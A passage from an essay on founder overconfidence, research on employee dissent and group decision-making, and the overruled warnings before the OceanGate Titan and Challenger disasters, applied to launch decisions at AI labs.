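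Carrying on could make sense from the inventor's own point of view. Åstebro and Simons cite a 1931 survey of 710 inventors, who mentioned love of inventing and the desire to improve things more often than financial gain. The centre considered giving firmer advice, but worried that people who stopped would not learn from the experience. An inventor may reasonably spend his own savings on something he enjoys, but this defence is weaker when other people bear the losses.

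Inventors did respond to commercial conditions once their products were on sale. Åstebro and Simons studied 48 inventions that reached the market and found that inventors withdrew a product sooner if analysts had expected imitators, and kept selling it longer if it had a price advantage. The sample is small, but it suggests that some inventors who would ignore a forecast will act on poor sales, much as Altman recommends in his rule about conviction and data.

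### Founders who run large companies

Most of these inventors worked outside any company. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017) compared founders with hired chief executives in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies, in *Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident Than Professional CEOs?* They found that founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and in calls with investors, and were more likely to issue earnings forecasts that proved too high.

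The fourth measure was how executives handled their stock options, which let them buy the company's shares at a fixed price. An executive whose salary and reputation already depend on one company has good reason to cash in valuable options early, so one who keeps them probably expects the shares to rise further. By this measure, too, founders were more likely to think the market undervalued their companies.

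The earnings forecasts are the most convincing of these measures because the researchers could compare them with actual earnings. Cheerful language may only be a habit of speech, and a founder may hold on to stock options out of attachment to the company. The sample contains only founders who built a large company and still ran it, so it cannot show whether unusually confident people found companies or success made these founders more confident.

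### Why successful founders make stubbornness look good

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, explains in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) why people who study only survivors will overrate risky behaviour. Risky behaviour produces more extreme results, both good and bad, so if the worst failures disappear from view, observers see its successes without most of the harm it does.

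Suppose 1,000 founders refuse to change their plans. Twelve build companies worth $1 billion and the rest end up with nothing. Another 1,000 are willing to change. Ten build billion-dollar companies, 500 build companies worth $10 million, and the rest fail. These numbers are invented, but they show how much looking only at billion-dollar companies can distort the comparison.

| | Refuse to change | Willing to change |
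|---|---|---|
| Billion-dollar companies | 12 | 10 |
| Average value of surviving companies | $1 billion | about $29 million |
| Average value across all 1,000 founders | $12 million | $15 million |

The flexible founders did better on average than the stubborn ones, and more than half of the flexible founders ended up with something, compared with about 1% of the stubborn. Yet a journalist who interviewed all 22 founders of billion-dollar companies would find that most had refused to change, and a comparison of the surviving companies would favour stubbornness even more strongly.

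The Waterloo centre produced a real sample of this kind. Cummer writes that journalists asked about successful clients, so his staff wrote more than 60 case studies, with another 20 to come. The staff estimated that, out of almost 12,000 ideas assessed, 200 to 250 clients had at least recovered their investment. The case studies covered only clients from this group, which is about 2% of the total.

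Startups that professional investors choose also often fail. Hall and Woodward, whose figures Åstebro and colleagues reproduce, studied 22,000 American companies backed by venture capitalists. The founders' shares ended up worthless in almost three quarters of them, although a few enormous successes raised the average value to $5.8 million.

Denrell and Christina Fang took the argument further in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), finding that people who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be worse forecasters overall. This held in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. A forecaster who makes many extreme predictions will sometimes be the only one to foresee an extreme event. One famous success against the consensus is therefore weak evidence of good judgement unless we also know how the person's other predictions turned out.

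We therefore cannot tell from founders' success stories, including those that Altman and Graham draw on, whether stubbornness helps or harms. If the stubborn founders in the example had built twenty billion-dollar companies instead of twelve, stubbornness would have helped, but we still could not have seen that from the success stories alone.

### What confidence can do for a founder

Cooper and colleagues thought extreme optimism might make owners more likely to succeed by helping them work long hours and get through early setbacks, but they did not test this. Overconfidence may also have another benefit. In Bernardo and Welch's model, overconfident people reveal information that the herd would otherwise lose.

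Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, provide the best case for confident leadership at companies like AI labs. They identified overconfident chief executives from their unexercised stock options and from how the press described them. Their companies spent more on research and obtained more patents and patent citations for a given amount of research spending, but only in innovative industries. Patents and citations measure whether an idea was new and useful to others, so the result does not show that these executives were good at noticing dangers.

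Optimists are also sometimes right when others are too gloomy. In Swedish surveys from 1996 to 2009, which Åstebro and colleagues discuss, entrepreneurs were more optimistic than other people about the national economy, and their forecasts were closer to what happened. They did not control the economy or have to sell it to investors, so this is some evidence that they saw it more clearly.

British data are less encouraging. Dawson and colleagues measured people's optimism while they were employees, by comparing the earnings they expected with what they later received. Among those who went on to work for themselves, the optimists earned less on average than the pessimists, and the difference was largest among the highest earners. Because the researchers measured optimism beforehand, success or failure in business could not have affected it.

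Being too certain can also reduce the experimentation that founders are supposed to be good at. Herz, Schunk and Zehnder had students and managers run a virtual ice cream stand, where they could keep adjusting an existing strategy or try a new one. In a separate task, participants answered trivia questions with ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. Those whose ranges were too narrow experimented less with the stand and made less profit. So even if optimism leads people to start companies, excessive certainty may keep them from finding out what is wrong with those companies.

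### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Founders can learn to test their beliefs more rigorously. For *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues randomly divided 116 Italian startups into two groups and followed them for about a year. Both groups had ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was workable. One group also learned to work like scientists by explaining why their business should succeed, deriving hypotheses from that explanation and testing them rigorously.

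Suppose a founder thinks busy parents will pay for home-cooked meals. An ordinary founder might ask parents whether they like the idea and mistake their politeness for support. A founder with the extra training would decide beforehand that, say, 20 of 50 parents must place a paid order, and would reconsider if only six did.

The founders with the extra training earned more revenue and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but they were no more likely to drop out in these early stages. Average revenue among such young firms can depend on just a few of them, so the revenue result needed a larger test.

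*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making: Large-Scale Replication and Extension* (Camuffo and colleagues, 2024) later reported on four randomised trials involving 759 firms. In this larger sample, the training did make founders more likely to abandon an idea. It also seemed to lead them to make a few major changes of direction, rather than none or many. This resembles Graham's description of good persistence, but here the researchers could attribute the difference to the training because they had assigned founders to it at random.

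The trials involved people who had signed up for a course, and their tests risked little. If fifty parents decline to buy dinner, a founder loses an afternoon and no one is harmed. To treat a safety claim the same way, a lab would have to decide before testing which result would make it delay the launch, and the test would have to reveal the fault before the public encountered it.

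## What experiments show about dissent in groups

A good safety test can delay a launch only if somebody reports the result, the leader gives the report enough weight, and the people deciding combine it with what each of them knows. If each step works 70% of the time, only about a third of good warnings get through. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are again invented.) Researchers have studied each step separately, mostly with students, nurses and office workers.

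### Why fewer reports can mean more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, joined a team of Harvard researchers counting medication errors in hospitals to find out whether better teams made fewer of them. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reported that, across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

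Edmondson then brought in a second researcher, who interviewed and observed the staff without knowing her findings. In the two units that reported the most mistakes, nurses said that mistakes were normal and that they were never afraid to tell the manager about one. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a more punitive unit, who said that after a mistake she was "made to feel like a two-year-old". Edmondson concluded that the number of reported errors depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. She thought willingness might matter more where errors have serious consequences.

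Suppose one ward makes 20 errors a month and reports 90% of them, while another makes 30 and reports 10%. The hospital's director sees 18 errors in the first ward and three in the second, and praises the second, although it made more errors. Likewise, if safety complaints at an AI lab fell, its chief executive would need an independent check, such as having outsiders review a random sample of test results, to tell whether the models had improved or the staff had given up complaining.

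Eight units is a small sample, and nobody had a complete count of the errors, so the units with popular managers may really have made more of them. The second researcher's interviews make Edmondson's explanation more likely, because he did not know which units had the high counts. Edmondson also found large differences between wards of the same hospital, which she attributed to particular doctors and nurse managers. A lab whose staff feel free to speak on average may therefore still have a team in which nobody feels free to.

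### Unspoken rules about speaking up

People also keep quiet when nobody has threatened them. For *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) interviewed employees of a large corporation and found them reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company. From this and three further studies, they identified five beliefs that employees take for granted:

- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
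- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will damage your career.

Only the last of these is plainly about punishment. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that speaking up sometimes "seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". So a manager who asks his staff whether they are afraid of him may get an honest "no" and still not hear about their doubts.

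Two of the beliefs could do particular harm in a founder-led AI lab. Employees have good reason to think that a founder identifies with the company's plan, since he probably wrote it. A tester who thinks she needs solid data before speaking up will hold back the warnings that come before any damage. Brundage complained that OpenAI demands overwhelming evidence of danger, but employees may apply that standard to themselves before a manager does.

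In *Employee Voice and Silence* (2022), Elizabeth Morrison, a management researcher at New York University, reviewed 158 papers from 2014 to 2021 on why employees speak up or stay silent. The review's most important finding comes from Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, who combined earlier studies and followed a group of employees for six months. They found that speaking up depends most on whether people think it will make a difference, while deliberately holding something back depends most on whether they feel safe. A leader who never punishes dissent but never acts on it may therefore make his staff feel safe and still get few warnings. *The Bridge*, from the psychologists' society SIOP, also notes some evidence that apathy silences employees more often than fear does. This supports the assumption in the earlier launch example that staff who expect nobody to listen will warn less often.

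Safety staff also have to raise problems, which is harder than making suggestions. Morrison's earlier review, *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014), notes that psychological safety matters more for raising problems than for making suggestions. In research covered by Morrison's later review, people felt prouder after making suggestions and more anxious after raising problems. Supervisors also gave more credit to high-status employees who spoke up, even when junior ones did so more often.

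Morrison thinks the largest gap in research on speaking up is the study of ethical objections. The standard questionnaires cover ideas for improving the organisation but not fraud, harassment or other misconduct, so the research is of little help in understanding companies where people knew of something serious and said nothing. Most of what we know about speaking up therefore comes from situations with lower stakes than warning about a dangerous model.

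### How power affects listening

Psychologists use estimation tasks to measure how much people listen to advice. For example, you might guess that a university charges $30,000 a year, learn that someone else guessed $40,000, and settle on $32,000. You moved a fifth of the way toward the other guess, so you gave the advice a weight of 0.2. Two equally well-informed people would usually do best by averaging their guesses, a weight of 0.5, but most people give advice less weight than that.

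See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, tested whether power makes this worse. In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. The researchers then randomly assigned them to write about a time when they had power over others, a time when they lacked it, or what they had recently eaten. Finally, participants saw another person's estimates, which were in fact the correct answers, and could revise their own.

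Participants who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for those who had written about food. They were also more confident in their first estimates, which were no more accurate than anyone else's. The people who wrote about food behaved much like those who wrote about lacking power, so the difference seems to have arisen because feeling powerful made people listen less, not because feeling powerless made them listen more.

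In another of the experiments, 126 students estimated tuition fees using real advice of varying quality. The final estimates of the students who felt powerful were off by $10,015 on average, and the others' by $8,748. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence. A second comparison provides stronger evidence. Averaging their guesses with the advice would have reduced the average error by $1,542 for the students who felt powerful and by $498 for the others.

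See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start business school, most of them still working, and asked their co-workers to rate how open each person was to advice. Those with more power at work got slightly lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.09, so power accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The link became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how good a leader the co-workers thought each person was. Co-workers tended to rate people who took advice as better leaders, so a chief executive who worries that listening will make him look weak may find that it makes him look like a better leader.

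A second set of experiments, reported in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012), used a similar writing task and found much larger effects. Students who felt powerful completely ignored advice on 65.6% of their judgments, compared with 34.2% for a control group. They also discounted experts as much as novices. When told that an adviser had been among the top 5% of earlier participants, they ignored the advice 56% of the time, compared with 6.7% for students who felt powerless. Students who felt powerful also felt competitive towards expert advisers, and encouraging them to feel cooperative made them listen to experts more.

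If this result is right, a founder may discount a safety expert *because* she is an expert. But there is reason for caution, because Harvard dismissed Francesca Gino, the paper's second author, after allegations of research misconduct (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). She denies the allegations (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025). Harvard had asked for the retraction of four of her articles, but not this one. However, six of her co-authors set up Many Co-Authors, a public record of her work (Bazerman, Minson and colleagues, *About 'Many Co-Authors'*), and it lists all four of the paper's experiments as studies by Gino.

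None of this shows that the data are wrong, but the size of the effect is another reason for doubt. In a version with coin jars, Tost and colleagues found average weights on advice of 0.14 for students who felt powerful and 0.63 for those who felt powerless, a gap more than five times as large as the one See and colleagues found with similar jars and essays. We can reasonably conclude that feeling powerful makes people listen somewhat less, but we don't yet know whether it makes them disregard experts in particular.

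The same caution applies to *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, by Tost, Gino and Larrick, since Many Co-Authors also lists all three of its studies as Gino's. In one of them, described in the Institute for Public Relations' *Power, Leadership Communication, and Organizational Culture*, 106 students formed 20 teams for a simulated climb of Mount Everest. The researchers concluded that leaders who feel powerful talk more, which makes their teams communicate less and perform worse, but only if the leader holds a formal position. A leader who talks too much could therefore keep team members from raising a warning at all.

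### Judging your own decision

Leaders often have to judge warnings about plans they chose themselves. Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the classic experiment on escalation of commitment, tested whether having made the first choice affects the next one. Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial officer of a struggling company. Half gave $10 million of research money to one of its two divisions, then learned how that division had done over the next five years. The other half learned that a previous officer had made the first choice. Everyone then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

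Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average, compared with between $8 million and $10 million in every other group. When the chosen division had done well, students who had chosen it gave it about as much as those who had inherited the choice. The difference appeared only after failure, which suggests that the students were defending their decision rather than simply continuing to think the division was better.

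Among the Waterloo inventors, past spending may have predicted later spending only because some inventions are expensive. Staw avoided this problem by giving every student the same budget and varying only who had made the first decision. But his students were spending imaginary money, and Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek found little sign of the effect when they repeated the experiment and adapted it to marketing decisions in *Escalation Bias* (1993).

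If the effect is real, a lab has a reason to have someone other than the executive who set a launch date judge warnings about that launch. This is difficult in a founder-led company because the founder has usually approved every important plan.

### Getting a group to use what its members know

Even a group that wants to hear bad news can miss it when each member knows only part of it. Suppose three managers are deciding whether to launch a model, and every reason counts equally. All three know the same three reasons to launch. Each also knows two reasons to wait that the others do not. Each manager therefore knows more reasons to launch than to wait, and comes to the meeting in favour of launching. But together they know six reasons to wait and only three to launch. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because only someone with all the facts can see the best choice.

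Facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up in discussion than facts that only one person knows, so discussion may not solve the problem. If each manager mentions any given fact she knows with probability m, a fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − m)³, and a fact that only one knows comes up with probability m. The table shows the average number of reasons the group would hear in a short discussion and in a thorough one.

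| Chance that a manager mentions a fact she knows | Reasons to launch | Reasons to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 of 3 | 1.2 of 6 |
| 80% | 3.0 of 3 | 4.8 of 6 |

In the short discussion, the case for launching still sounds stronger. The managers can leave more confident because they have heard others repeat their own reasons. The thorough discussion brings out the case for waiting, but people who already agree have little reason to keep talking.

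Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) ran the first experiment on hidden profiles, in which the facts are split up so that the best option looks worse to each member of a group. Groups of students chose among candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the groups had a hidden profile, only 18% did. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

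In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether dissent helps groups make decisions. They had 135 three-person groups choose among four job candidates in a hidden profile task. Before the discussion, each person read part of the information and picked a candidate. The researchers then formed some groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate and others whose members disagreed.

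Groups that started out agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed did significantly better, even when every member had started with a wrong choice, and better still when one member had favoured the right candidate from the start. Most of the improvement came from more intense discussion, much as in the table. The groups that disagreed also gave less of their attention to facts that everyone knew or that supported their existing views, but this contributed less to the improvement.

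The most useful part of this result for a lab is that a dissenter can improve a decision even when she is wrong. A tester might object to a launch because she thinks the model will leak private data. She may be mistaken, but an engineer answering her may mention a different fault that he had assumed everyone knew about. A chief executive who counts only the objections that turn out to be correct will miss this benefit.

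### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

If disagreement helps, a company might appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against a plan regardless of what they really think. This seems safer than waiting for a sincere objector, since nobody has to risk a career and nobody takes the criticism personally.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, suspected that groups would respond differently to a sincere dissenter than to someone playing a part. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), she and her colleagues Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had one of three kinds of devil's advocate. People came up with more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the devil's advocates, even one who really held the view he had been told to argue. Nemeth thinks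 that people search harder for alternatives when they see someone take a real risk for an unpopular belief. They also know that no argument will change what a devil's advocate says, so they may treat the exchange as a formality.

An appointed critic can still be better than none. In a 1990 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. Nemeth and her colleagues measured the ideas people produced, not whether they made the right choice. Assigning someone to criticize a lab's launch plans is probably useful, but it doesn't replace hearing from the employees who think the plans are dangerous.

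### What disagreement costs a team

Dissent takes time and can make people dislike one another. Researchers who survey working teams usually separate task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart, 2003) combined the existing studies and found that both kinds went with worse performance, although many researchers had expected task conflict to help. The correlations were −0.23 for task conflict and −0.22 for relationship conflict, so each accounted for about 5% of the differences in performance between teams.

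Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn combined the results of 116 studies, covering 8,880 groups, in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (2012). Groups with more relationship conflict, or personal friction, tended to perform worse, but task conflict, or disagreement about the work, made little difference on average. The link between task conflict and performance was more favourable in top management teams, in teams that could disagree about the work without falling out, and in studies that measured the quality of decisions. An executive meeting about a launch is closer to these conditions than to those in most of the studies.

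The surveys cannot show that conflict caused the poor results, since a failing team has more to argue about. They also measure a different kind of disagreement from the one in the hidden-profile experiments, where Schulz-Hardt's groups disagreed once, before a discussion that ended in a decision. A team that reports frequent disagreement may be having the same argument every week because nobody settles it, which would use up time without bringing out new facts.

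Even so, a company cannot debate every choice at length, and much of its work consists of small decisions where delay does more harm than a mistake would. The limits worked out earlier suggest saving long debates for decisions that could do the most harm. An extra week of argument is justified when a launch could do 200 times more harm than good, while the colour of a button can be settled quickly.

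### From student groups to executives

The experiments probably make dissent look easier and more effective than it is in a company. A student in an experiment has no career to protect and is unlikely to see the rest of the group again, whereas an employee who objects to a launch has to work with the same people the next day, and the chief executive can fire her. The hidden-profile groups also had no boss, so their dissenters needed only to persuade equals.

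Executives also differ from students in ways that may help them. They know their colleagues' strengths and have a great deal at stake, which gives them a reason to seek good advice. See and colleagues cite research in which powerful people paid closer attention to information that served their goals. A founder might therefore listen well to a warning if the goal is to avoid a disaster, but treat it as a distraction if the goal is to meet a launch date.

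Power was also assigned at random, so the students who wrote about having it knew no more about coins than the rest and had no reason to discount advice. A chief executive may have gained his position by being right more often than his advisers, and giving their advice little weight could then be sensible. Any record he keeps of past disagreements with them should treat safety separately, because being right about products does not show that he can judge whether a model is dangerous.

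The researchers also knew which advice people should have taken, because they could count the coins, look up the tuition fees and identify the best candidate. But after a launch goes smoothly, a chief executive may never learn whether the tester he overruled was wrong or the fault she warned of has not appeared yet.

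## Engineers overruled at OceanGate and NASA

After a fatal accident, investigators recover the wreckage and question witnesses, so they can often determine whether an overruled engineer was right. Inquiries of this sort followed two accidents. OceanGate, a founder-led startup, lost its submersible Titan in June 2023 when it imploded, killing five people. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. Nobody holds such an inquiry when a warning proves false, so the two accidents show how leaders came to dismiss correct objections, but not how often objections are correct.

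### The inspection that ended in a dismissal

Stockton Rush co-founded OceanGate, ran it and was its chief pilot. He wanted to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, in Titan, a submersible whose carbon-fibre hull was made of many thin layers bonded together. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), no government or recognised outside body ever certified or inspected Titan.

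Rush told Smithsonian magazine in 2019 that commercial submersibles had gone more than 35 years without an injury. He said regulations had made the industry "obscenely safe" but had also kept it from innovating. In 2018 he had told Rob McCallum, an expedition leader who urged him to have Titan certified, that he was tired of industry players using safety arguments to stop innovation. A long record without injuries could mean either that the rules are too strict or that they work.

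David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, was responsible for the safety of crews and passengers. In January 2018 he inspected Titan before his team took it over from the engineers. In his report for OceanGate (2018), he noted visible gaps and separated layers in pieces cut from the ends of the hull. He warned that repeated dives could weaken the bonds between the layers and asked for a scan of the whole hull before anyone dived in it. He also wrote that the engineering director had refused to give him the test records for the viewport.

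Rush met Lochridge the next day, with three other staff present, and recorded the two-hour argument. "No-one is dying under my watch - period," Rush said, according to a transcript quoted in the BBC's *Boss of Titan sub firm said*, adding that the project was one of the safest things he would ever do. The Coast Guard's investigators found that Rush also acknowledged hiring Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but said Lochridge's view of how to proceed was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days after the meeting and never formally answered his report.

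Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency that OceanGate had dismissed him for raising safety concerns, and OceanGate sued him for sharing confidential information with the agency. The agency, which had a backlog, never began its investigation, and an email it sent to the Coast Guard about the case did not arrive. Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December 2018, citing the emotional toll. The Coast Guard now thinks early government action might have led OceanGate to follow the regulations or give up its Titanic trips.

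After a submersible conference in February 2018, more than 20 specialists outside the company also signed a letter warning Rush that his "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. They had hoped to send it through the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, but the society decided that the letter fell outside its rules. Rush received a draft anyway, called the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to complain, and said he was leaving the society.

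Both objections reached Rush, so in this report's terms he overruled them rather than ignored them. He may also have been sincere. His co-founder Guillermo Sohnlein told the 2024 hearing that carbon fibre was hardly a new idea and that Rush was himself the first to test the design (Associated Press, 2024).

### A crack in the first hull

In April 2019 Rush took three people down to 3,760 metres in the Bahamas. One of them, the experienced submersible operator Karl Stanley, heard noises like gunshots from one part of the hull. The Coast Guard has published the emails that followed as *Extracted Emails Mr. Stanley in exchanges with Mr. Rush, OceanGate* (Stanley and Rush, 2019).

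Stanley told Rush that the hull probably had a defect, and that waiting could at worst disappoint customers and cost money, while going ahead could kill people. He also asked whether Rush would still take dozens of people to the Titanic before knowing what had caused the noises if he were paying for the project himself and had no investors or customers waiting. This is a good question for anyone with a launch date, because it sets aside most of what the leader would gain by not waiting.

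Rush replied that one experience was not enough to judge the hull, that he was planning more tests, and that he would shut down the company before operating an unsafe submersible. He said he valued Stanley's advice "on many things, but not on assessment of carbon fiber pressure hulls". In effect, he denied that Stanley was a peer on this question, as Elga's rule allows. Stanley agreed that he was no expert on carbon fibre but said he did not need to be. He argued that if the noises all came from one area, something was wrong there, and no expert could predict how the hull would behave until OceanGate identified the problem.

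Stanley also promised not to organise industry pressure, because he thought it would make someone "as determined as you MORE likely to go ahead with dives". If he was right, the specialists' letter may have made Rush more determined to dive.

On 29 May, a pilot with a flashlight found a crack about four feet long inside the hull. Rush sent Stanley his reply on 2 June and did not mention the crack. The Coast Guard does not establish when Rush heard about it.

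OceanGate's response to the crack partly supports Rush's claim that he would follow the data. That spring, the engineering director had refused to approve the Titanic trip because the hull was flexing too much, and Rush had agreed to more test dives. OceanGate took no customers to the Titanic in that hull. After a pressure test, it lowered the hull's depth limit to 3,000 metres and built a new hull.

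But Rush had first wanted to grind out the crack and dive again within three weeks, according to a former director. OceanGate told customers that the expedition had lost its support ship, without mentioning the crack. In July it fired the engineering director who had withheld his approval. He testified that Rush said board members wanted either Rush or him to go, and added, "It's not going to be me."

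When the head of the engineering team suggested titanium for a future hull, the chief operating officer told him that Rush would consider only carbon fibre. Graham describes persistent founders as keeping their goal but giving up methods that aren't working. Rush's goal was to take people to the deep sea and carbon fibre was his method, so his refusal to consider other materials looks more like obstinacy, or escalation of commitment, than persistence.

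### The bang on dive 80

The second hull made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before OceanGate took passengers to the Titanic in it. OceanGate did not know how many deep dives the hull would survive. When an engineering contractor asked about this, the company answered that its monitoring system would detect growing damage. Acoustic sensors picked up cracking noises, and strain gauges measured how the hull deformed under pressure. An engineer from the University of Washington laboratory that worked on the system told investigators that, between dives, the data could help OceanGate decide whether the hull was still fit to use. He said the system was not designed to predict a collapse during a dive.

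In July 2022, as Titan was rising from the wreck on its 80th dive, counting those of the first hull, the people aboard and a support crew in a small boat on the surface heard a loud bang. Five of the eight acoustic sensors recorded the noise, and the other three were not working. The strain readings jumped at the same moment.

The hull also behaved differently on later dives. For an undamaged hull, a graph of strain against depth should be close to a straight line. From dive 81, the line bent in about the shallowest 500 metres. OceanGate did not see this because it had plotted strain against time instead of depth. The change was obvious when investigators plotted the same readings against depth after the accident.

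Rush concluded that the hull had probably shifted in its frame. His new engineering director, a software engineer OceanGate had promoted, noticed the jump in strain and told him. The Coast Guard found that neither man had the expertise to interpret it. Nobody removed the liner to look at the inside of the hull, and Titan made three more dives that summer. Staff then asked to bring it home for inspection but were told shipping would cost too much. OceanGate didn't answer an offer of a cover for C$1,750, and Titan spent most of the winter uncovered in a Newfoundland parking lot.

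On 18 June 2023, on dive 88, the hull collapsed with Rush and four others inside. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that layers of the hull had probably separated at the end of dive 80, according to Popular Science's *OceanGate’s ‘Titan’ went on 7 dives with a damaged hull before implosion*. The hull suffered more damage, "of unknown origin", after dive 82. The Coast Guard suspects that freezing weather and long tows through rough seas made the damage worse. Lochridge had never seen this second hull, but he had described the danger of separating layers in 2018.

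The inquiries differ on how much Rush understood. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) blames OceanGate's inadequate engineering and flawed analysis of the sensor data, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* calls the company's strain analysis inconsistent. The Coast Guard leaves open whether OceanGate failed to review the data, misunderstood it or wilfully ignored it. Rush boarded Titan himself, so he probably thought it would hold. The risk to his own life gave him a strong reason to be careful, but it could not correct his estimate of that risk.

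### What staff learned about objecting

The Coast Guard lists OceanGate's "toxic workplace environment" among the main causes of the accident. It found that the company fired senior staff, and let others fear being fired, to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. One contractor testified that when she questioned Rush's explanation of the bang, OceanGate's director of administration told her she had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset". She flew home early. The director disputes her account.

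OceanGate's manual gave a mission director the power to cancel a dive, and required cancellation if a dive accumulated three "strikes", or significant safety problems. Investigators found no dive that OceanGate had cancelled for that reason. On a 2021 dive, Titan could not release its weights normally, and the mission director told Rush, who was piloting, to drop the whole weight tray. Rush resisted because he had no spare, and losing the tray would have ended the season's dives. According to the mission director, who heard it from a crew member, Rush asked the others aboard to agree to wait on the seabed for up to 24 hours, saying that otherwise the company would go out of business. They eventually released enough weight to surface, and the co-pilot left the expedition.

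OceanGate's board did little to restrain Rush. One member, a retired admiral, recalled that Rush rarely sought the board's advice. Matthew McCoy, an employee who served in the Coast Guard Reserve, testified that Rush had said he would "buy himself a congressman" if the Coast Guard became a problem.

Some of these accounts come from people who left OceanGate on bad terms, and Rush cannot answer them. The emails, the recording of the 2018 meeting and the sensor readings are harder to dispute because they date from before the accident. After the Coast Guard's report, an OceanGate spokesman offered condolences and said the company had cooperated fully and had since closed, according to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*.

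Besides his conviction, Rush was also under financial pressure. In the year before the accident, he advanced the company $1.85 million, and it asked employees to go without pay for a time. A less confident founder with the same debts might also have dived. But confidence probably made it easier for Rush to believe he did not need an inspection that he could not afford.

### The night before Challenger

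NASA in 1986 was a large government agency with formal reviews before every launch. Morton Thiokol, a Utah company, built the two solid-fuel rockets that helped lift the shuttle, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each rocket came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition, pressure pushed the joints slightly open, and the rings had to spring into the gap quickly enough to hold back the hot gas, but rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold.

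On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a hard frost forecast in Florida, engineers and managers from Thiokol and NASA held a teleconference. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger accident, reconstructed the call in its June 1986 report. Thiokol first recommended that NASA not launch until the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. The O-rings would probably be at about 29°F (−2°C) the next morning.

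Thiokol's engineers had chosen 53°F because that was the temperature of the coldest launch so far, in January 1985. After that flight Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, found that hot gas had leaked past the first O-ring in two joints and left black soot. In laboratory tests, an O-ring at 75°F had taken 2.4 seconds to close a gap, while one at 50°F had not closed it after ten minutes.

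Other evidence counted against a link between cold and leaks. Gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, although Boisjoly thought the soot from the cold flight showed a much worse leak. The rings had not leaked in small-scale tests at 30°F. The engineers could not say at what temperature a joint would fail, or how likely it was to fail at 29°F. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't, and said only that the cold was "away from goodness".

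The engineers had stronger evidence than they realised. Both sides compared the temperatures only of flights that had O-ring damage, and saw damage in both warm and cold weather. The Commission also included the flights without damage.

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This calculation would not have proved that the joint would fail at 29°F, but it would have been hard to dismiss as inconclusive. As with Titan, people already had the readings they needed but had plotted them in a way that hid the pattern.

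### How the burden of proof moved

Marshall's managers criticised the recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineer there, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the rocket programme, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

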